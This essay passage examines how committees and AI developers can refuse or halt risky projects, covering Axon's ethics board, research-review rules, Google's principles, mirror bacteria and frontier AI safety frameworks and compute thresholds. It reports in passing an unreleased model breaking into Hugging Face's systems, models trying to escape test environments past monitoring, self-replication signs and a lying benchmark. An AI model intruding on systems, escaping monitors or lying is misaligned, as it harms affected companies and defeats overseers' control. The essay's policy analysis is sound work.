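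Axon returned to face recognition in December 2025, when it and the police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing body cameras that could detect people on two watch lists, of 6,341 and 724 names. About 50 officers took part, according to an Associated Press report in the Sentinel Colorado. The software did not alert the officers to matches, which staff analysed later at the station.

In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Axon's chief executive, Smith (2025), described the trial as early field research rather than a product launch. He argued that the technology had become much more accurate and that the rules for overseeing it were clearer, and he promised that a person would check every match. He also wrote that Axon had continued laboratory research since 2019, the year it agreed not to develop face-matching products while the technology remained unreliable.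 Whether Axon kept that agreement depends on where one draws the line between research and development. The board that obtained the agreement no longer existed by 2025, so it could not rule on the question.

Friedman told the Associated Press that Axon should publish its evidence that the technology had improved. He thought a pilot was a good idea in principle, but objected that this one lacked transparency and accountability. Axon would not name the supplier of the face-recognition software. Documents obtained by CBC News later identified the supplier as Corsight AI, an Israeli firm, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026).

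Edmonton's police also had to send an assessment to an outside regulator, Alberta's privacy commissioner, but did so only on the day they announced the trial. The commissioner said the trial had begun without her approval, Biometric Update reported. She was still reviewing the project in April 2026. That October, Axon announced its newest body camera without mentioning face recognition.

### The Taser drone

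The dispute that ended the board concerned Project ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot. Axon proposed a small pilot in which police would use the weapon only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. The board studied the idea for more than a year and voted 8 to 4 against the pilot in May 2022.

The former members later explained the vote in a report, which the Policing Project summarised. They took seriously the possibility that the weapon would save lives by replacing guns. But some officers had already misused ordinary Tasers on children, elderly people and people under restraint, and the new weapon might lead police to use force more often. A literature review the board had commissioned found mixed evidence on whether Tasers increase the use of force. Members also feared that police would use the weapon disproportionately against Black people and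 other marginalised groups. Axon was willing to accept meaningful safeguards, but the majority did not trust every police agency to enforce them.

The board knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so it also drew up conditions for a responsible pilot. It required that the weapon never fire autonomously, that officers try to calm a situation first, and that a police agency get authorisation from legislators before using it.

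About a week after a gunman attacked a primary school in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced a much bigger plan to develop Taser drones for schools and other public places, along with cameras that streamed live video and AI meant to detect attacks. The board had never considered this use, though its operating principles required Axon to consult it first. Friedman told The Markup, in *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), that he had begged Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the board.

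On 6 June, four days after the announcement, nine of the twelve members resigned. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had always known they were only advisers, and that Axon had rejected their advice before. They objected that Axon had rushed ahead without consulting them on a plan for the kind of constant surveillance they had warned against for years, and said they had lost faith in the company as a partner.

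Smith then paused the project. The 8–4 vote had not stopped the Taser drone, but the public row did, at least for a time.

The Markup found in 2023 that Axon appeared to have removed the old board's reports from its website, though the Policing Project still had copies. This is a good reason for a committee to keep its own publishing channel. Axon had by then set up an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which it describes as independent although an Axon executive vice president led it. The council still exists, but according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*, it looks at only a limited number of early-stage products each year. Axon declined to let The Markup interview the council's members and would not say whether they were advising on the drone.

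Shareholders also objected. The Jubitz Family Foundation, which promotes alternatives to violence, proposed that Axon stop developing the weapon and complained that Smith had not committed to heeding the new council. Axon replied that armed drones could save lives. It estimated that police could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of the fatal police shootings it analysed, but gave The Markup no details of the analysis.

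As of September 2023, Axon had no Taser drone for sale but was still exploring the idea. That July it had bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, some of which can distract people with a bang as loud as a semi-automatic rifle. *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police* (Roebuck, November 2026) reported a $1.2 billion deal covering the United States and Canada. Selling drones to police does not require arming them, so neither deal shows that Axon has revived the Taser drone.

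Roebuck's *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (2026) describes a similar system at Deltona High School in Florida, where remote pilots can use drones against an attacker. The drones carry sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel instead of Tasers. Axon's ethics board could influence only Axon, so even a binding veto would not have stopped another company from building drones like these.

### Why some refusals held

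The committees at Google and IBM stopped projects because company procedure required their agreement. Lemonaid reviewed deals before Google accepted them, and IBM's board declined the client's request itself. Their members were managers and executives with enough authority to enforce a refusal. Axon's board had only an advisory role, so Smith could set aside its vote.

Timing also made refusal easier, because Google and IBM had not yet begun the work they turned down, and neither had Axon when it gave up face recognition in 2019. By 2022, however, Axon had a proposal for a pilot and a chief executive who had championed armed drones in a book three years earlier. None of these cases shows a company committee stopping a project that the chief executive was determined to pursue. The lending deal comes closest to a costly refusal, but it was one client's request to a company with many other sources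 of income, whereas a frontier AI developer's next model may be its main product.

Being outsiders gave the members of Axon's board some power. They could resign without losing their livelihoods, and their resignations drew more attention than an employee committee's probably could have. But they could use that threat only once, and after they left, Axon chose their replacements and gave the new council a narrower job.

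A developer that wanted its committee to be able to refuse a training run would therefore need to combine features that these companies kept separate. The run should not start, or pass a later gate, without the committee's approval. Some members should come from outside the company and have their own staff inside it, along with the right to publish their reasons. Any change in a project's purpose should send it back for review, which would have required a review of Axon's move from police work to schools.

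The directors could keep a power to override the committee, as long as they had to vote on any override and publish their reasons. They could still abolish the committee. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from Axon's board, told The Markup that ethics is good but "law needs to be a backstop".

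## Setting the grounds on which a project may be refused

A committee that can refuse a project needs agreed grounds for refusal. Without them, a refusal can look arbitrary, and the project's leaders cannot tell what they would have to change. The main grounds are risk to the people studied, a forbidden purpose, a system that cannot work, a lack of consent from those affected, and the possibility of an irreversible catastrophe. Most of these were developed for projects very unlike an AI training run, and some apply poorly to one.

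### Risk to the people studied

Medical research has the most detailed rules. In the United States, an ethics board may approve a study only if it meets every criterion in section 46.111 of the federal regulations. The eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* gives the full text, which comes down to these requirements:

- The researchers keep risks to participants as low as they can, through sound design and by using procedures that patients would undergo anyway.
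- The remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits for participants and the importance of the knowledge.
- The choice of participants is fair.
- The researchers seek informed consent from each participant, or from someone legally entitled to give it, and document it unless the rules allow an exception.
- Where appropriate, the researchers monitor the data for signs of harm and protect participants' privacy.
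- Participants who are easily pressured, such as children and prisoners, get additional safeguards.

A refusal on these grounds is hard to overturn. University officials may not approve a study without the board's approval, though they may turn down one that the board has approved. Axon's chief executive had no such restriction and set aside his board's vote on the Taser drone.

Under the second criterion, boards "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The regulation gives an effect on public policy as an example. A board reviewing a face-recognition study would therefore ask whether the volunteers had agreed to be photographed and whether the researchers would store the pictures securely, but not whether a government might use the finished software to track dissidents.

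Most AI research is never judged against these criteria. The regulations cover research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, so they usually don't apply to a company spending its own money. They also cover only research on human subjects, meaning living people with whom the researchers interact or whose identifiable private information they use. Reusing identifiable information is exempt if the information is publicly available. A developer that pays for its own training run and collects its text from public web pages would normally avoid review for both reasons.

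The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found in *Looking before we leap* (2022) that ethics committees examine how researchers carry out a study but not its effects on society. Committees traditionally review a project once, before it begins, although many harms in AI research become visible only later. Their members are often unpaid and may lack the time or training to judge AI proposals. The report draws on a literature review, workshops with 42 people from public and private AI research institutions, and interviews with eight experts.

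Several notorious projects passed institutional review, including image-recognition systems whose makers claimed the software could identify gay people or criminals from photographs. These approvals may have been correct under the rules, because the people most at risk were not study participants. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended that committees ask researchers for a statement on wider social effects, and that they review high-risk projects at several stages.

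Oxford University was less dissatisfied with the existing system. Its central research ethics committee began reviewing its procedures for AI in 2023 and helped to organise a half-day workshop in March 2024. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers and committee members at the workshop generally agreed that the established principles and processes were a good basis for AI studies. Some worried that committees would be too strict, treating a project as high-risk merely because it used AI for a minor task such as turning results into artwork.

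As a result of the workshop, Oxford is setting up a panel of AI specialists to advise its committees and a register of AI studies, and it is considering "rolling review" for projects likely to change while under way. The organisers found it harder to act on wider social effects, and suggested that funders, data banks and the bodies that approve new technologies might be better placed to assess them. Oxford's staff were judging their own system, so their confidence in it is weak evidence that it works. Their suggestion about wider effects is more persuasive, because Stanford divided the work in much the same way when it assigned wider harms to a panel tied to funding.

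The restriction on long-range effects is also justified. Without it, a board could weigh a study's influence on public policy, and could block research on drug legalisation because its members disliked the likely findings. Experts in protecting patients also have no special ability to predict how other people will use a discovery.

This ground therefore gives reviewers little basis for refusing a training run. They could use it to require a developer to look after the contractors who label disturbing images, or to get permission before training on users' private conversations. These requirements would change how the developer works without stopping the run. If reviewers fear that the finished model will help someone make a weapon, the rules for protecting participants do not apply, because the potential victims are not participants.

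### A forbidden purpose

A company can also rule out certain uses in advance. Google did so in 2018, after a dispute over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google had signed the contract in September 2017. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that about 4,000 employees signed a letter the following April arguing that the company "should not be in the business of war", and that about a dozen resigned. Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reports that the head of Google's cloud business told staff in June that the contract would lapse in March 2019.

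Google then published a set of AI principles with a list of four kinds of application it would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- surveillance that breaks international norms;
- technologies meant for ends that conflict with human rights or international law.

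The first item was weaker than it looked, because Google would still go ahead with a risky project if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The weapons item was a real but narrow prohibition. Software that picks out vehicles in drone footage can help someone aim a missile, but its makers could say its principal purpose is to analyse images, so it is unclear whether the principles would have ruled out the contract that prompted them. Google also promised to continue working with the military in other areas, including cybersecurity, recruitment, and search and rescue.

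The list lasted less than seven years. In February 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google had removed the section on weapons and surveillance. Google's *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the new principles, did not mention the deletion. It cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that companies and democratic governments should work together to support national security. Google would now judge each project by whether its benefits substantially outweighed its risks, which had been the test for the first item on the old list. It would also consider whether a project needed custom development or used widely available general-purpose technology.

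In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, after what Tom's Hardware described as an internal ethics review. Google's reviewers could evidently still object to a project's purpose after the written ban had gone. But in April, The Next Web reported, the company agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", although more than 600 employees had signed a letter opposing such a deal.

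Google's contract with the Pentagon states that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or autonomous weapons without adequate human supervision. The Decoder reported that Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks this wording has no legal weight, so ignoring it would not breach the contract. The contract also gives Google no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions. A Google spokesperson said in a public statement that the company was still committed to the principle behind the wording (Washington Examiner, *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*). Alex Turner, a researcher at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, called it "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" (Axios, *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*,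 2026).

The employees had less influence than in 2018, a contrast Nolan (2026) also draws in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. When the War Department announced its classified agreements, it named eight companies and stressed that it did not want to depend on any single vendor. If Google had refused, the department would probably have lost only one of several good models.

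A purpose rule is also difficult to apply to general-purpose models. A model that can write code and interpret images may help an engineer balance a grid or an officer choose targets, and when pretraining begins, the developer may not know who will buy access. Sofia Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently, and resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her resignation letter, in which she wrote that she could imagine AI helping to decarbonise power grids, but not "this type" of general-purpose AI in the present world.

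Reviewers could use a ban on military purposes to refuse a specialised training run, such as reinforcement learning that rewards a model for selecting targets. They would struggle to use it to refuse general pretraining, since nearly any broad skill has some military use. For a general model, the rule is more useful in the sales contract, along with a right for the developer to cut off access.

### A system that cannot work

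Reviewers can sometimes refuse a project without judging whether its purpose is good. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar, Horowitz and Selbst argue that debates about AI ethics too often assume that systems do what their makers claim. They sort the ways AI fails to work into four groups: impossible tasks, engineering mistakes, failures after release, and false or exaggerated claims. A task may be impossible in principle, because the system's inputs have no real connection with what it is supposed to predict, or in practice, for example because nobody can collect suitable data.

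Predicting criminality from a face is an example of the first kind. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, then at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reported that a neural network could separate photographs of convicted criminals from those of other Chinese men with nearly 90% accuracy. The two sets of pictures came from different sources. In *Physiognomy's New Clothes* (2017), Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov pointed out that in the published examples only the non-criminals wore white collars, and the criminals seemed to be frowning. The network could have scored well by detecting clothes and expressions.

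Even if the system really were 90% accurate, it would be of little use to the police. Suppose 100 men in a city of 10,000 men will commit a serious crime, and the system is right about 90% of them and 90% of everyone else. It would flag 90 future offenders and 990 innocent men, so about 92% of the men it flagged would be innocent.

This ground is practical because reviewers can ask the applicant for evidence without first settling a moral disagreement. It also matches why many projects already end, since technical trouble was the most common reason in Chappidi and Singh's survey.

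Reviewers risk mistaking difficulty for impossibility. Experts have often underestimated what machine learning could do, and a committee that funded only methods already known to work would fund very little research. A reasonable compromise is to let researchers investigate a doubtful idea but not let anyone use it on the public. A task that is impossible in principle deserves less patience, because more data and computing power will not create a connection between the data and the outcome if none exists.

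Reviewers of frontier models usually worry that training will succeed too well, but they can also refuse a project on the ground that its safeguards may not work. Suppose a developer wants to begin a run and argues that monitoring software will catch the model if it tries to break out of its test environment. If the software has never caught such an attempt in a realistic test, reviewers can refuse to let the run start until it has, without having to prove that the model would try to escape.

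### No consent from those affected

In medicine, each patient can give or refuse informed consent individually. Some projects affect whole communities, whose members cannot opt out one at a time. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) provides for collective consent. Before approving a project that affects Indigenous peoples' lands, a state should consult them in good faith to obtain their free, prior and informed consent. The declaration is not a binding treaty, but campaigners and some courts rely on it.

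Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) faced this demand. Like the British SPICE project, it concerned cooling the Earth with reflective particles. The researchers, led by the chemist Frank Keutsch, wanted to send a balloon about 20 kilometres up, release a kilogram or two of material such as calcium carbonate, and measure how the particles behaved. Harvard set up an outside advisory committee in 2019 to examine the plans.

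The first flight, planned for 2021 from Kiruna in northern Sweden, would test only the balloon and its equipment and would release no particles. In February of that year the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people of northern Europe, wrote to the advisory committee together with three Swedish environmental groups. They objected that the project had arranged the flight without any dialogue with the Saami, the Swedish government or Swedish civil society. They also argued that the technology itself was too dangerous to develop and could weaken efforts to cut emissions.

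In March the advisory committee recommended postponing the flight until the team had consulted people in Sweden, and the Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, withdrew. The flight never took place. In March 2024 Harvard announced that Keutsch was no longer pursuing the experiment.

The equipment test posed almost no physical risk to anyone in Kiruna. The Saami Council objected mainly to what the research might lead to, which an American ethics board should leave out of its decision. Asking for consent gave people a way to raise that objection. But because the Council opposed the whole line of research, better consultation might have produced a clearer refusal rather than an agreement.

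Giving everyone affected a right of refusal would be unworkable for a technology that affects the whole planet, because some group will always object. The people who might benefit also have a claim to be consulted. If reflective particles could make heatwaves less deadly, families in the hottest countries could reasonably complain that nobody asked them before the research stopped. It is also hard to say who can consent on behalf of a people, let alone humanity.

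A frontier developer has the same problem on a larger scale. A model that could cause a worldwide disaster exposes billions of people to that risk, and few of them have agreed to it. But aircraft and power stations also put strangers at some risk, and most people accept that risk under rules made by governments they can vote out. The closest equivalent for a training run would be a law requiring permission from a public authority. Lack of consent could then justify delaying a run until the authority approved it, but the authority would need other grounds for deciding how much risk to accept.

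### A catastrophe that nobody could undo

In December 2024, 38 scientists called on their colleagues not to create mirror bacteria. Their article, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, appeared in *Science* with a technical report of about 300 pages. One of the 38, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up that goal.

Many of life's molecules have a handedness, like a pair of gloves. Natural proteins are made of left-handed building blocks, while DNA and RNA contain right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Chemists can already make some mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Nobody has made a mirror cell, and Adamala and colleagues thought it was at least a decade away.

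They argue for stopping so early because a mirror bacterium that escaped might spread through soil, plants and animals, with no natural enemies to limit it and no way for people to recall it. Immune systems detect and destroy bacteria partly with molecules that fit other molecules of the right handedness, so many of these defences might fail against it. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not reproduce in it, and predators might be unable to digest it. It could still grow on nutrients that have no handedness, or on ordinary natural sugars if engineers gave it the means to digest them.

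Each step is uncertain, and no safe experiment could test the whole chain. Adamala and colleagues therefore recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in containment, unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They asked funders to make clear that they would not support work aimed at creating such organisms. They did not want to stop research on mirror molecules.

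The response so far has consisted mainly of meetings and recommendations. Donors set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund to pay for discussions among scientists and policymakers. In February 2025, participants at a biotechnology summit at Asilomar, California, signed a statement against creating mirror life. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. None of these measures binds laboratories, and it is difficult to decide which research to restrict. A mirror ribosome (the part of a cell that assembles proteins), for example, would help chemists make mirror drugs but would also be a major step towards a mirror cell.

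Refusing to build mirror cells was easier than most refusals because none existed and no company depended on making them. By contrast, gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, was already under way when governments began to restrict it.

#### The precautionary argument and its reply

The reasoning is a form of the precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. It doesn't specify what the measures should be. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and campaigners issued in 1998, adds that those proposing an activity should bear the burden of proof. Reviewers applying this stronger version could refuse a project because its backers had not shown that it was safe.

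The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because refusing a project can be dangerous too. If every option carries some risk of serious harm, a rule against taking such risks forbids every option, including doing nothing.

A trial of heart-attack treatments shows how much harm refusing a project can do. ISIS-2, published in *The Lancet* in 1988, tested aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase in 17,187 patients. Within five weeks, 13.2% of those given neither drug had died of heart attacks, strokes or similar causes, compared with 8.0% of those given both. If a committee had delayed the trial by a year, and 100,000 patients would otherwise have received both drugs in that time, about 5,200 more of them would have died. Nobody could have identified which patients died because of the delay,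 and no investigator would have questioned the committee about them.

Reviewers cannot settle the matter by comparing expected deaths, because no existing method can estimate the chance of catastrophe precisely enough. Suppose a training run would produce a model able to speed up medical research enough to save 100,000 lives. If the run also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected loss is 80,000 lives, and the run looks narrowly worthwhile. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is 800,000 lives, and the run looks terrible.

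The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), suggests when to set such calculations aside and avoid the worst outcome. Drawing on John Rawls, he gives three conditions: the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could end in a disaster they cannot accept. He adds that the disaster must be a realistic possibility, which keeps reviewers from blocking a project over a far-fetched danger.

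Mirror bacteria come close to meeting all of these conditions. The probabilities are guesses, the worst outcome is appalling, and chemists can pursue most of the expected medical benefits with mirror molecules alone. Frontier AI fits the second condition less well because its developers expect enormous gains, which may matter a great deal to a person with an incurable disease. The case for refusing a training run is therefore stronger when the developer could get most of the benefit another way, for instance by using an existing model or training a narrower one without the dangerous skill.

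The case for refusal also depends on who else is building. If a rival will finish a similar model six months later, a developer's refusal only delays the danger by six months. The delay may still be valuable if someone uses it to improve safeguards. Adamala and colleagues had the advantage of writing at least ten years before anyone was likely to succeed, which left time to persuade every laboratory able to try.

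Of the five grounds, only this one could justify refusing a general training run because of what the finished model might do. It is also the easiest to abuse, since almost anyone can describe a disaster that nobody can rule out. Reviewers who rely on it should set out the steps by which the disaster would happen, as Adamala and colleagues did, and state what evidence would change their minds. Developers can turn such an argument into a capability threshold in their safety frameworks, so that reviewers know in advance which findings should stop a run.

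## Writing thresholds that say when a training run must not start or continue

Most developers write their capability thresholds as rules of the form "if a model reaches capability X and safeguard Y is missing, we will do Z." OpenAI has such a rule for hacking. A model can reach the top level, "Critical", by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and building working attacks on them without human help (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*). The safeguards include isolated test environments, limits on the model's access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for its weights. In August 2026, OpenAI halted work that lacked these safeguards when it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached this level.

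A company agrees to a threshold before it has spent anything on the run, so a manager who has spent $90 million of a $100 million budget will find it harder to argue for finishing. The threshold's effect still depends largely on its wording. If it requires only "adequate" safeguards, somebody has to judge what is adequate, and if it forbids only release, training can continue.

The developer also has to notice in time that a model is approaching the threshold. Early versions of Anthropic's policy put the warning line well below the danger line, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in training methods, and tested again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. A model just below the warning line would therefore be at no more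 than two-thirds of the danger line at the next test. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

### Whether the rules bind training or only release

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Not all of their own frameworks promise as much. The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* (April 2025), Anthropic's policy of July 2026, and the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework.

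| Developer | Does the rule bind training? | Who decides | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes at the Critical level; at the lower "High" level, only release | Company leadership, on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group | Leadership can reject the advice; OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a risky system without similar safeguards |
| Anthropic | Only in two situations, both of which depend on competitors | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board can change the policy |
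| Google DeepMind | No fixed rule for training; release and some internal use need an approved safety case | Internal governance bodies | Google may make its own compliance depend on what other developers do |
| Meta | Yes at the critical level: "Stop development" | A leadership team | The rule applies only if Meta finds no way to reduce the risk |
| xAI | No; the numerical criteria are for release | xAI's own staff | xAI chooses the tests and the passing scores |

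OpenAI and Meta come closest to a rule that would stop a run. At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development "irrespective of deployment plans". The first draft of its framework, from December 2023, allowed only models that scored "high" or below after safeguards to "be developed further". Both versions let training continue once safeguards have reduced the risk enough, but the older one tied the decision to a score.

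Meta's instruction is the shortest, but a model reaches Meta's critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes on the company's list. If a model made an attack much easier without being essential to it, Meta could keep training the model but could not release it to the public.

xAI used exact numbers, which are easy to check but can still be lenient. One of its conditions for release was that a model be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that puts models under pressure to lie. A model that lied in 49% of cases would pass.

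Google DeepMind requires a safety case before it releases a model that has reached one of its thresholds. In September 2025 it extended the requirement to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research.

A rule that applies only to release would not have covered the Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework because models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds that it had mostly written in 2023. In September, the company argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would add a check during training whether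 or not a model had crossed a capability threshold, but OpenAI was still working on the framework to implement it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-known promise to stop training appeared in the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy grouped precautions into "AI Safety Levels", each meant for more dangerous models than the last. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not have adequate precautions in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. The policy had a narrow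 exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

Over the next two years Anthropic loosened several details but kept the central promise. In October 2024 it replaced tests chosen in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also decided that early signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own would prompt more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. That May it decided that its third security level no longer had to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders.

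Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) replaced the whole structure. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company describes the recommendations as the way to keep catastrophic risk reliably low, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The company's main reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen when it dropped the promise.

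Two commitments to delay development remain, and both apply only to what the policy calls "highly capable" models. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it must match their precautions before continuing. Neither commitment applies when a close competitor takes too few precautions. In cases outside these commitments, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

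A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or if AI's contribution to research plausibly doubles the pace of progress and seems likely to increase it further. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in that year.

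In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be met if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, even if it would have been far slower without AI. This keeps the threshold focused on runaway acceleration, but AI could already be doing most of the work of advancing the field without triggering the rule. Acceleration is also difficult to measure. The testing organisation METR examined the question with extensive access to the company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic had removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative.

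Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether development goes ahead. If their case relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger from other developers' models, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects some of the directors. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust, but doesn't need its consent.

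#### The critics' case

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every lab's safety promises worthless. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post, readers argued over whether the original promise to pause had been unconditional. One pointed out that if Anthropic had meant to pause only when others adopted equivalent policies, it could have said so in the policy in 2023.

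The criticism grew as Anthropic's models improved. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit chaired by the physicist Max Tegmark, published a statement condemning the company for racing to build self-improving AI. The statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web, and its organisers cited the February decision as evidence. Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker all signed it. The statement gathered more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit.

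Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has not returned to the old promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he had proposed slowing the growth of capabilities, but said this did not mean halting training. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to publish proposals on the speed of research. Anthropic can also hold a model back when no rule requires it to. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company said on 30 November it had paused the general release of new advanced models.

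Anthropic's argument about competition reasonably explains why a company might not want to promise an indefinite pause, but it is a weaker reason for dropping every unconditional commitment to stop. Anthropic could have promised a pause of, say, 60 days whenever safeguards fell behind. It would have lost some of its lead but not its place in the industry. Critics are also right that the change matters even if Anthropic behaves exactly as it would have under the old policy. Before February 2026, an employee or journalist could compare a missing safeguard with a written duty to pause, but now they must also know how Anthropic judges its rivals.

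### Computing power as a trigger

Legislators have mostly used a simpler trigger, the amount of computation used to train a model. A developer can calculate this before the run begins. Pretraining takes roughly six arithmetical operations per weight for each token, a short piece of text that the model learns from. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, had 405 billion weights and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which required about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

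Under the EU's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California and New York set their threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. The Llama model falls between the two thresholds. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 20,000 such chips would reach 10²⁵ in about two weeks and 10²⁶ in nearly five months. A review body could therefore use the project plan to calculate when a run will cross either threshold.

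Computing power measures effort, however, and better methods let developers achieve the same result with less of it. If these methods became three times as efficient every year, a model that needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations today would need 4 × 10²⁵ next year, already below the American threshold, and about 1.3 × 10²⁵ the year after.

A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would already miss some powerful models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, according to a December statement by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, described in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of them had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning, and argues that this low compute use is bad news for proposed treaties that rely on monitoring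 large clusters of chips.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying only on the 10²⁶ FLOPs training threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

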